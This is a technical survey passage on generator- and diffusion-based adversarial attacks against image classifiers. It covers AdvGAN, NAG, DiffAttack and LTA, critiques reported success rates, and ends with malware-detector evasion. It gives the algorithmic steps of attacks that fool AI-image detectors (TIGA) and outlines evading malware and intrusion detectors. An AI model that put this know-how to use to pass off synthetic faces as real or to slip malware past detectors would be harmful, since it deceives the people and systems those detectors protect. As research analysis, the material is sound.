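Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added that third network in an attack called AdvGAN. The generator takes a real image x and returns a perturbation G(x), so the adversarial sample is x + G(x). The training objective adds three terms:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv is the classifier loss. It is low when the classifier f gives x + G(x) the label t that the attacker chose. In the experiments, this was Carlini and Wagner's logit penalty with a margin of zero.
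- L_GAN is the realism loss, the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). It has the same form as V, but the discriminator compares original images with altered ones.
- L_hinge is the size penalty, the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). If c is 3, a perturbation of length 2 costs nothing and one of length 5 costs 2.

The constants α and β weight realism and perturbation size. The size penalty is a soft limit, since a perturbation longer than c can still give a lower total loss if it lowers the other terms enough. When comparing attacks on small images, Xiao and colleagues also capped the ℓ∞ norm of every perturbation at 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

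One round of training works like this:

1. Run a batch of images through the generator and add each perturbation to its image.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the altered images from the originals more reliably.
3. Run the altered images through the classifier, whose parameters stay fixed, and compute the full objective.
4. Adjust the generator to lower it.

The attacker needs the target's parameters to train the generator, but afterwards needs only the generator. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". The distinction may matter less than it seems, since someone who has had the parameters could usually keep a copy and run an iterative attack later. The generator's main benefits are that it is fast and can be given to someone who never had the model.

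The attack also worked on 100 larger photographs, making Inception v3 return a randomly chosen wrong label every time with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the altered one in 49.4% of 500 trials, about as often as they would by guessing. This is weak evidence that the discriminator makes samples look realistic, because a change of at most 2.5 brightness levels would be hard to see whatever method produced it.

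### Attacking a model through a distilled copy

An attacker who can't see the target's parameters can still use AdvGAN by distilling the target into a surrogate model. To do this, the attacker queries the target on images from outside its training set and trains the surrogate to give the same outputs. In the static version, the attacker does this once and then trains the generator against the surrogate.

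The surrogate may match the target on ordinary images but not on altered ones, which it has never seen. The dynamic version corrects this by alternating two steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate.
2. Send the generator's latest samples to the target, and retrain the surrogate to match its outputs on these as well as on the original images.

The table gives success rates for attacks with a chosen label. A, B and C are three small networks that classify MNIST digits.

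| Target | Full access during training | Dynamic distillation | Static distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

Updating the surrogate made a large difference on every model except C. The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why it did well there even without updates.

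The black-box attack by Xiao and colleagues relies on transfer in the usual sense, because the generator learns from the surrogate's gradients and its samples then have to fool a different model. Xiao and colleagues say that the attack doesn't depend on transfer. The method resembles the one Papernot and colleagues used against Amazon and Google, except that the new queries are the generator's samples instead of small gradient-sign steps. Papernot and colleagues needed as few as 800 queries. Xiao and colleagues don't give a number, so it is hard to say whether the generator uses queries more efficiently.

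### A score of 92.76% that means the attack mostly failed

Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST model, adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, as a public challenge. AdvGAN took first place among black-box attacks with a score of 92.76%. The leaderboard on the contest's page, *mnist challenge*, lists this score under "Accuracy", the share of adversarial samples that the model still labelled correctly. The model therefore mislabelled only 7.24% of AdvGAN's samples, including any digits it would have got wrong without an attack.

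With full access to the model during training, AdvGAN reduced the model's accuracy to 88.93%, so about 11% of samples succeeded. It still outperformed the other attacks in the comparison. Carlini and Wagner's attack left accuracy at 91.69%, PGD at about 93.7%, and FGSM at 95% or higher.

*GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this mistake. It cites the same result as "a 92.76% attack success rate", although the model resisted nearly every sample.

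AdvGAN's results against other defended models were also modest. Xiao and colleagues made samples on undefended networks and tested them on versions of the same networks defended by one of three kinds of adversarial training. AdvGAN succeeded more often than either FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its success rate was below 17% in 12 of them, and its highest was 29.5%.

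Carlini and Wagner's attack was also at a disadvantage in this test. It searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and with a margin of zero it can stop as soon as a sample crosses the undefended network's decision boundary. Such a sample can fail against the defended network if that network's boundary is even slightly different.

### A generator of universal perturbations

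Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method finds one universal perturbation at a time, and repeated runs tend to give similar ones. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to produce many different ones. The generator takes ten random numbers and returns a perturbation that an attacker can add to any image. Its last layer applies the tanh function, which outputs values between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10, so no pixel value changes by more than 10 brightness levels.

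NAG replaces the GAN's discriminator with a fixed classifier. A discriminator needs real examples to compare with the generated ones, and nobody has a collection of real universal perturbations. The generator learns from two equally weighted losses.

The fooling loss is −log(1 − q), where q is the classifier's confidence in its original label after the image is perturbed. It falls from about 3 when q is 0.95 to about 0.1 when q is 0.1. With this loss alone, the generator could return the same effective perturbation every time, similar to mode collapse in an ordinary GAN. The diversity loss discourages this. Mopuri and colleagues add two different perturbations to the same image and reward the generator when the classifier's outputs differ. This encourages variety only indirectly, since it compares the classifier's outputs and not the perturbations.

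Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 photographs. Averaged over 100 perturbations, each generator changed between 78% and 96% of the labels given by the classifier it had trained against. The standard deviations were less than three percentage points, so the high averages didn't come from a few unusually effective perturbations.

The perturbations also transferred better than the earlier ones. On the 30 pairs of different classifiers for which both methods have results, NAG changed 62.6% of labels on average and the earlier search changed 52.3%. The paper's overall averages, 65.7% for NAG and 57.7% for the earlier search, aren't quite comparable because they cover different sets of classifiers and include tests on the classifiers used to make the perturbations.

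### Comparing the altered image with the original

The generator that Naseer and colleagues trained in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* also learns from a frozen classifier, which the paper calls a discriminator. The paper's main technical contribution is a loss that compares the surrogate's logits for the altered image, a′, with those for the original, a:

−log( e^(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k e^(a′_k − a_k) )

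The generator learns to maximize this quantity, which is the cross-entropy for label y computed from the changes in the logits instead of the logits themselves.

The difference matters most early in training, when the perturbation barely affects the classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the surrogate gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit is 0.95 − 1, or −0.05. With the new loss, all the differences a′ − a are close to zero, so the softmax gives every class a probability of about 0.001. The gradient is then about −0.999, which is 20 times larger in magnitude.

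The classifier's parameters never change, so the loss can't force the classifier to stay confident on the original images, although Naseer and colleagues also describe it that way. The loss does improve transfer. A generator trained with this loss on paintings against ResNet-152 changed 75% to 87% of labels on four other networks, compared with 66% to 79% for ordinary cross-entropy.

The generator's success against adversarially trained networks depended on how long it was trained and whether its output was blurred. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and changes limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel, a generator trained on paintings fooled three other ordinary networks on at least 98.9% of images and three adversarially trained ones on 65% to 75%. Slightly blurring the generator's output raised the success rate on the adversarially trained networks to between 76% and 85%, but lowered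 it a little on the ordinary ones. Longer training raised the success rate on ordinary networks and lowered it on adversarially trained ones, so Naseer and colleagues stop training early when they expect an adversarially trained target.

### Disrupting the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the classifier's labels from the loss as well. Their generator returns an altered image, which they clip to the perturbation budget. They then run the original x and the altered image x′ through a frozen classifier up to a middle layer, and train the generator to maximise

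‖f_mid(x) − f_mid(x′)‖²

where f_mid is the list of numbers that the layer computes. Like the iterative attacks on internal features, this one avoids the last layers because they differ too much between networks. Middle layers tend to detect similar textures, while disturbing the first layers, which detect edges and colours, takes larger changes. An attacker has to test several layers to find a good one, but the best choice for a given surrogate was the same for every target.

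With changes limited to 10 brightness levels, attacks trained with this loss transferred much better than those from two earlier generators, Naseer and colleagues' and the older GAP. The table gives the average share of labels that each attack changed on networks other than the surrogate. The surrogates in the first three rows are ImageNet classifiers.

| Surrogate learned from | Generator trained on | GAP | Naseer and colleagues | Nakka and Salzmann |
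|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | 80,000 paintings | 72.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 41.2% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Paintings, comics or X-rays | 59.0% | 50.0% | 68.5% |

Paintings worked as well as photographs, so an attacker with a suitable surrogate doesn't need the same kind of data as the target. The attacker doesn't need much data either, since all three methods improved little beyond about 5,000 photographs. X-rays worked poorly, probably because they contain too few of the textures found in photographs.

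The perturbations also worked on a different task, object detection. Generators trained on comics to attack ImageNet classifiers reduced the average score of four object detectors from 62.7 to 10.0 out of 100. The two earlier generators reduced it to 22.2 and 21.1. This test allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

Strong adversarial training stopped the attack almost completely. A ResNet-50 trained with PGD samples misclassified 53.7% of ordinary images, and Nakka and Salzmann's generator added only 3.3 percentage points to that error. GAP added 5.8. Nakka and Salzmann object that the high error on ordinary images makes the defence impractical. Against networks with ensemble adversarial training, their generator added 33.7 points to an error of 24.6%. Naseer and colleagues may have done so well against defended networks because those networks had also gone through ensemble adversarial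 training.

### GE-AdvGAN edits the gradient

GE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's discriminator and size penalty but changes how the generator learns from the classifier. In AdvGAN, the gradient for the generator's parameters W is the product of two factors:

∂L_adv/∂W = ∂L_adv/∂x′ · ∂G(x)/∂W

The first factor describes how the classifier's loss responds to the altered image x′, and the second how the image responds to the generator's parameters. The first factor can overfit to the surrogate, just as it does in plain iterative attacks. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a more general direction:

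1. Make ten copies of the altered image and add random noise to each.
2. Convert each copy into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, multiply them by random factors close to 1, and convert the result back into an image.
3. Compute the input gradient for each copy, average the gradients and keep only the signs.

This brings the averaging over transformed images used in iterative attacks into the generator's training. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later presented a broader framework for editing gradients in this way.

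Zhu and colleagues generated adversarial samples using four convolutional networks, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and tested them on seven networks, three of them adversarially trained. Against networks other than the one used to generate the samples, GE-AdvGAN succeeded on an average of 77% of images, compared with 64% for NAA, the strongest iterative attack in the comparison, and 32% for AdvGAN.

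The improvement over AdvGAN is probably exaggerated. In these tests, AdvGAN fooled its own surrogate, Inception v3, on only 54.7% of images. In Xiao and colleagues' test, it made the same architecture assign a chosen wrong label to every image, with a perturbation limit about one-sixth as large. The test images and settings differed, but the low rate on the surrogate suggests that Zhu and colleagues' version of AdvGAN was badly tuned.

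### Does the discriminator help?

Papers use "discriminator" for two different things, so an attack described as having one may not contain a GAN. The table shows what each generator works with.

| Attack | Generator's input | Fixed classifier's role | Discriminator that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | An image | Loss on the label | Yes |
| NAG | Random numbers | Loss on the label, plus diversity | No |
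| Naseer and colleagues | An image | Loss on the change in logits | No, although the paper uses the word |
| Nakka and Salzmann | An image | Loss on a middle layer | No, although the tables use the word |
| GE-AdvGAN | An image | Edited gradient of the label loss | Yes |

(In AdvGAN's dynamic version, the classifier is a surrogate that the attacker updates between rounds.)

Only Xiao and colleagues tested the discriminator's effect directly. When the attacker had full access to an MNIST network, the complete AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of images. Without the realism loss, the rate fell to 91.1%. When they also replaced the size penalty with one that penalizes every perturbation, however small, it fell to 86.2%.

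This result is surprising because the discriminator only adds a constraint. The generator could have learned the same perturbations without it, and the classifier loss doesn't reward realism. The discriminator may have made training easier, or the remaining loss terms may have needed new weights after it was removed. A single test on small images of digits can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show whether the adversarial samples transfer to other models.

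There is also little evidence that a discriminator keeps perturbations small. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, AdvGAN changed each pixel value by an average of about 15 brightness levels, out of a permitted maximum of 16. GE-AdvGAN, with the same kind of discriminator, changed it by about 14. Both attacks changed almost every pixel by nearly the maximum, so the hard limit seems to have restricted the perturbations more than the discriminator did.

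### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues included seven generators in their February 2026 benchmark, which allows changes of up to 16/255 and no queries. The table gives success rates on four of the 13 networks and the average over all 13.

| Attack | What guides the generator | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP (Nakka and Salzmann) | Distance in a middle layer | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
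| CDTP (Naseer and colleagues) | Change in logits | 99.2% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | Features of two transformers trained without labels | 90.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 42.5% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Edited gradient and a discriminator | 90.1% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | A diffusion model | 51.3% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| ADA | Attention maps and varied outputs | 89.4% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 38.4% | 44.1% |
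| FAP | Selected image frequencies | 68.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 41.8% | 42.8% |

On ordinary convolutional networks, LTP is as good as any attack in the benchmark. It falls behind OPS, the best iterative attack (91.2% on average), mainly on some vision transformers and most of the defences. On ViT, for example, LTP succeeds on 53.5% of images and OPS on 90.6%.

GE-AdvGAN's 18.1% on ViT is barely better than the 14.5% for a simple momentum attack. Zhu and colleagues had tested it only on convolutional networks, so their results could not show this weakness. DSVA does best on ViT, which suggests that the surrogate's architecture is part of the cause.

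None of the generators does much better than roughly 40% against the adversarially trained network, and that 40% probably comes from errors the network was already making. Nakka and Salzmann's attack also failed against a network trained with PGD samples.

The comparison between generators is also rough, because some of them may have learned from a network other than ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate. An attack normally succeeds most often on its own surrogate, but GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.1% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%. DSVA and ADA show a similar pattern. The caption to the generator results doesn't name the surrogate, though the captions for the other types of attack do.

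### When is a generator worth training?

A trained generator is much faster than an iterative attack. On one graphics card, Zhu and colleagues' generator processed 2,218 images a second, while the iterative attacks in their comparison processed between 1.3 and 13.4. At those speeds, altering 10,000 images takes the generator less than five seconds, a momentum attack about 23 minutes and NAA more than two hours.

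These times exclude training, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how long it took. If it took one hour, the generator would be faster overall than the momentum attack after about 27,000 images, and faster than NAA after about 4,700. An iterative attack is therefore better for altering one photograph, while a generator may be better for altering every frame of a long video.

Naseer and colleagues trained their generator for ten passes over about 80,000 paintings, which takes roughly 800,000 gradient computations. A ten-step iterative attack could alter 80,000 images with the same number. Some attacks average over many copies of the image at each step, and the generator saves computation after fewer images when compared with these, because they compute many more gradients per image.

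AdvGAN has a much smaller speed advantage over single-step attacks than over optimisation-based ones. Xiao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 samples took AdvGAN less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation-based attack like Carlini and Wagner's more than three hours. Because FGSM needs no training, speed alone would rarely justify using a generator instead.

A generator is also less flexible than an iterative attack. AdvGAN's objective contains one chosen label, so an attacker who wants ten different labels would have to train ten generators or redesign the network to accept the label as an input. With an iterative attack, the attacker only has to change the target label t in the loss.

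Xiao et al. and Mopuri et al. suggest that defenders could use fast generators to supply samples for adversarial training. But the classifier changes as it learns to resist those samples, so a generator trained beforehand gradually becomes less effective. The defender would have to keep retraining the generator alongside the classifier, which takes up some of the time the generator saves.

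## Can a generator make adversarial inputs that are not small changes to real ones?

A generator can make adversarial inputs that are far from any real example, either by rebuilding a real input with larger changes or by producing a new one from random numbers. Such inputs get past defences that only cover small perturbations. But an input made from random numbers has no original to take its true label from, so someone has to check that the classifier has mislabelled it.

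### Searching a generator's latent space

An attacker can make adversarial inputs with an ordinary GAN, trained only to produce realistic data, by carefully choosing the generator's input. That input, normally a list of random numbers, is called a code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Similar codes usually give similar images. A small change to the code for a handwritten digit might thicken a pen stroke, which changes some pixels a lot but still leaves a plausible digit.

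Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN and also an "inverter", a network that turns a real image x into a code I(x). Their attack looks for the code z closest to I(x) for which

f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

where G is the generator and f the classifier. The simplest version of the search works like this:

1. Sample 5,000 codes close to I(x), decode each into an image and query the classifier for its label.
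2. If no label differs from the original one, widen the search range by 0.01 and repeat.
3. Otherwise, keep the closest code that changed the label.

The search needs only labels, so it also works on random forests. With a different encoder and decoder, it works on sentences too. However, it takes many queries. The average distance to a successful code was 1.24 for a random forest and 1.61 for a more accurate neural network, both trained on MNIST. At 5,000 queries for each 0.01 of distance, that is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 queries per image. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it ran about four times faster. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) instead adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces much more realistic images.

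Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did away with the original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people and that the classifier labels differently from them. Ordinary adversarial samples are a special case. Their GAN is class-conditional, which means that its generator takes a class s as well as a code z, and it includes an auxiliary classifier c that learns to recognise the classes. The attack starts from a random code z⁰ and searches for an image of class s that the target classifier f labels t, by minimising

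L = L₀ + λ₁ · L₁ + λ₂ · L₂

- L₀ = −log f(t | G(z, s)) is low when the target classifier is confident in the wrong label t.
- L₁ is the average of max(|z_i − z⁰_i| − ε, 0) over the numbers in the code. It keeps the code near its random starting point, since otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same image.
- L₂ = −log c(s | G(z, s)) is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises class s.

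The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The search follows gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target. Song and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has plenty of data, and trained the GAN on the test images as well as the training images.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) builds the attack into the GAN's training instead. The generator's loss includes the target classifier's score for the intended class minus its highest score for any other class. Lowering this loss trains the generator to produce images that the classifier mislabels, so the attack doesn't need a separate search for each image.

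### Why guarantees for small perturbations do not apply

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a budget ε can change the classifier's label for a given image. But shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is an ℓ∞ change of about 1. That is far outside a certified budget of 0.1, even though people still read the same digit. Adversarial training has a similar gap, because it usually prepares the classifier only for inputs close to its training images.

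The table compares Song and colleagues' attack with small-perturbation attacks on the same models. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces that the classifier labels female or male.

| Defence | Data | Success of small perturbations | Success of unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Second certified defence | MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
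| Adversarial training | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial training | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two success rates measure different things. A small-perturbation attack must fool the classifier on the images it is given. In the tests on certified defences, the unrestricted attack produced 1,000 images per digit that the classifier mislabelled. Its success rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class, so it excludes searches that failed to fool the classifier. Despite these results, the certificates remain valid for the perturbations they cover.

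An attacker could instead fool a certified model by using a larger perturbation budget. With budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, PGD reached success rates of 86.0% and 83.5% on the two certified models, but the changes were obvious. When people saw a PGD sample next to a real digit, they identified the PGD sample 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. They identified the generated digits less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, but still more than the 50% expected from guessing.

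Networks that resist small perturbations don't seem to be better at resisting changes in a generator's latent code. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) compared the two kinds of robustness and found no positive association.

### Is the classifier really wrong?

The main objection to unrestricted attacks is that the target classifier may have labelled the generated image correctly. A slightly perturbed photograph keeps the label of the original, but the only label for a generated image is the class the attacker intended. The search also favours images whose class is doubtful. If the attacker wants a 1 that the target classifier labels as a 7, an image that really looks like a 7 counts as a success unless the auxiliary classifier rejects it.

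In some of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the search changed a classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. "Tower" may be the correct answer for these altered images. They acknowledge that their method assumes that a small enough change to the code preserves the class.

The same difficulty arises with text. In one of their tests, a model must classify whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original second sentence was "The man is walking his dog". When the search changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", one model classified the pair as an implication, which is clearly wrong. Another model changed its answer from "contradiction" to "neutral" when the second sentence became "A man is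 winning a race". That answer is defensible, since the sentence could be about another man.

Researchers have tested the objection by asking people to label the images, but what such a test shows depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues asked whether 20 altered digits looked handwritten. People answered yes 88% of the time for samples made against the random forest and 71% of the time for those made against the neural network. These answers don't show whether the digits stayed the same, because an altered digit can look handwritten and still have become a different digit.

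Song and colleagues paid five online workers per image to choose the class it belonged to, or to say it belonged to none, and took the majority answer. On real MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time, so the workers were reliable. They accepted 86.6% and 88.8% of the images that had fooled the two certified models, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the supposed 1s, perhaps because an extra stroke easily turns a 1 into something else.

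Some accepted images may also be ambiguous, because an image passes the majority vote even if two of the five workers disagree. But the transfer results suggest that most of the accepted digits were clear. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the accepted images that had fooled an adversarially trained MNIST model. An ordinary ResNet's labels matched the human labels on 92.7% of them. If many of the images had been ambiguous, the labels would probably have matched less often. This also means that the samples transferred poorly, although adding an ordinary perturbation of up to 0.3 reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 73.8%.

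The human check has worked best on easy tasks. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because they are less ambiguous than the classes in CIFAR-10. But a generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so its "true" gender is only what the workers judge it to be.

Software testers face the same problem when they generate inputs to find errors in a classifier. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five such tools, two of which use generative models, with the help of 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the inputs as valid. They agreed with the assessors on validity 78% of the time. However, the inputs did not always keep their expected label. The checks compare an image with the classifier's training data, so they accept a clear 7 even if it began as a 1.

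*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore relied on human labelling, with 364 participants and two assessors per image. Human labelling can settle most cases, but it is slow and expensive. Without it, a success rate for generated images is best read as an upper limit.

### DiffAttack

Most recent work uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. The GANs in the attacks above each covered a narrow domain, such as digits or faces, and the attacker often had to train them. Stable Diffusion is a public diffusion model that handles almost any photograph. It comes with an encoder that turns images into codes and a decoder that turns the codes back into images.

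Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which they describe as the first attack to use a diffusion model. The attacker needs Stable Diffusion and a surrogate classifier with known parameters, but sends no queries to the target. DiffAttack encodes a photograph and runs the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards, which gives a slightly noisy code. It then adjusts this code 30 times to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

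- The attack loss falls as the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the final image rises.
- The transfer loss measures how strongly the diffusion model links particular parts of the image to the name of its class. Lowering it spreads this attention evenly over the image.
- The structure loss keeps the layout close to the original's, using the diffusion model's record of which parts of the image resemble one another.

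The second loss treats the diffusion model as another surrogate to fool, but it adds little. With Inception v3 as the surrogate classifier, adding it lowered the other networks' average accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.4%.

Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with five pixel-based attacks and two other attacks without a pixel budget. It transferred best with four of the six surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks from 89.4% to 39.2%, compared with 40.9% for the best baseline. Its images were statistically closer to real photographs than those of the pixel-based attacks. Like the baselines, DiffAttack rarely made a network predict a label the attacker had chosen in advance.

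Later tests were less favourable. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DiffAttack averaged 48.2%, or 44.5% excluding its surrogate, below even the 52.7% for variance tuning. They attribute the low rate to DiffAttack's emphasis on changes that people won't notice.

Stronger competitors explain only part of the difference, because DiffAttack's own success rate was also lower in the benchmark. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MobileNet-v2 mislabelled 77% of DiffAttack's samples in the original paper but 51% in the benchmark. Another group later also measured about 51%, so the original result may depend on the particular trained networks or settings.

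### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, published that later comparison in March 2026. Their attack, LTA, needs the same access as DiffAttack but skips the denoising. It uses only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, and adjusts the code z for 150 steps to minimise

−average of L(f(T(Dec(z))), y) + λ · average of max(|x′_i − x_i| − ε, 0)

Dec is the decoder, T is random resizing and cropping, f is the surrogate, and x′ is the decoded image. The second term penalises pixels that change by more than ε = 16/255. The attack also smooths the change to the code every ten steps to remove small artefacts.

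The table shows some of Shaar and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and GI-FGSM are pixel-based attacks. The average covers nine networks, including the surrogate. The typical pixel change (root mean square, in brightness levels) is calculated from their image-quality scores. The last column comes from a test in which eight people saw 50 images from each method and judged whether each was original or modified.

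| Attack | MobileNet-v2 | ViT | Average | Typical pixel change | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 97.8% | 39.4% | 83.4% | 12 | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 65.3% | 15.7% | 52.2% | 13 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.5% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 17 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 91.4% | 71.3% | 89.9% | 20 | 19.0% |

LTA had the highest average of the eight attacks in the study because of its results on the vision transformers. P2FA did better than LTA on every convolutional network except the surrogate. LTA also did best against five defences, averaging 70.8% compared with 47.9% for the strongest baseline.

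The penalty barely limits the size of the change. With λ = 10, exceeding the limit by four levels at every pixel would add a penalty of about 0.16. The attack can outweigh that by lowering the correct class's probability from 5% to 4%. Varying the limit from 4 to 32 levels left the success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5% to 89.9%. The typical change of 20 levels would be impossible under a strict limit of 16, so LTA's results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that enforce a strict limit.

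The baselines also don't include OPS, which had higher rates in the February benchmark than LTA has here, on both VGG-16 (98.8% against 92.8%) and ViT (90.6% against 71.3%). The BFA attack had similar rates on these two networks in both studies, so the comparison is probably fair.

DiffAttack's images looked original to people three times as often as LTA's, although the study had only eight participants. They judged whether an image had been modified, not what was in it, so the study doesn't show whether such large changes preserve the true label.

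### Passing AI-made images off as real

The true-label problem does not arise when the target is a detector of AI-made images, because everything a diffusion model produces is AI-made. The detector is wrong whenever it classifies one of the model's images as real. *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, July 2026) presents an attack on such detectors. The attack starts from random noise, with a description and a rough layout of a face, and steers an unmodified diffusion model as it generates the picture.

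The attacker needs three surrogate detectors with known parameters and the target's confidence scores. At each of the 50 denoising steps, TIGA does the following:

1. Predict the finished image from the current noisy code.
2. Use the surrogates' gradients to find a direction that should make the image look more real to detectors.
3. Mix this direction with random ones to get ten trial directions, and query the target on both sides of the current code along each.
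4. Average the trial directions, weighted by how much each raised the target's score, and combine the result with those from earlier steps.
5. Shift the noisy code in the resulting direction, by less as the image nears completion.

This comes to 1,000 queries per image. Du and colleagues tested TIGA on four detectors that were each more than 95% accurate, using the other three as surrogates for each target. Every image that the target had originally recognised as AI-made passed as real after the attack. Square Attack had a success rate of 99.9%, and R²BA, an attack designed for such detectors, 99.6%, so TIGA's main advantage was better image quality on an automatic measure.

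TIGA also had more freedom and information than these baselines. Both could query the target 1,000 times, but the baselines had no surrogates and could change each pixel of a finished image by at most 16 levels. TIGA has no such limit and may alter hair colour or skin tone. The queries contributed more to its success than the surrogates did, since its success rate fell to 82.8% without the queries and to 93.5% without the surrogates.

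The next table shows how often five detectors that the attack never used labelled the images as real. Each range covers the four choices of target.

| Detector | Before the attack | TIGA |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.9% | Over 99% |
| DIRE | 90.6% | Over 99% |
| Uni | 21.3% | 47% to 68% |
| Effort | 22.1% | 67% to 86% |
| PGC | 4.3% | 22% to 49% |

The first two results mean little, because those detectors already missed most of the unaltered images. Du and colleagues had trained all five on pictures of objects from other generators, which may explain why they struggled with faces. On the other three detectors, TIGA clearly did better than the baselines, although one baseline, BruSLe, reached 54% to 60% on Effort. The tests used a single diffusion model that generates only faces, so it's unclear whether the attack would work as well on other kinds of image.

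## How well do GAN-made attacks work on malware and intrusion detectors?

In published tests, GAN-based attacks have cut the share of malware or malicious traffic that detectors catch from more than 70% to almost zero. Most of these tests changed only the list of numbers that the detector reads, without checking whether a working program or a real network connection could produce the changed numbers. GAN-made samples may be more useful for training detectors, because a training sample doesn't have to run.

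### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

A single change may stop a program from working, whereas an image file still opens after an attacker changes its pixels. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues give an example in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021). If an attacker replaces a program's call to WriteFile, a Windows function that saves data, with a call to ReadFile, the program does something different. Changing an arbitrary byte can make it crash. Network packets must also keep a valid structure.

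Small changes are also hard to define for API calls. Changing a pixel's brightness by ten levels is a bigger change than changing it by one, but there is no clear way to decide whether WriteFile is closer to ReadFile or to a function that writes to the Windows registry. Gradient attacks rely on small steps, so they are hard to apply to features like these.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the difficulty as a mapping φ that turns a real object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). For software, φ usually can't be reversed. Some vectors match no program at all and others match many, so finding a vector that fools the detector doesn't give the attacker a program. A real attack must also meet four constraints:

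- **Available transformations:** The attacker can make only certain changes to the object, for example additions but not removals.
- **Preserved semantics:** The object must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.
- **Plausibility:** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** The change must survive steps such as the removal of unused code.

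Changing a real object to alter one feature often alters others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call "side-effect features". These extra changes may undo part of the attack.

### How MalGAN works

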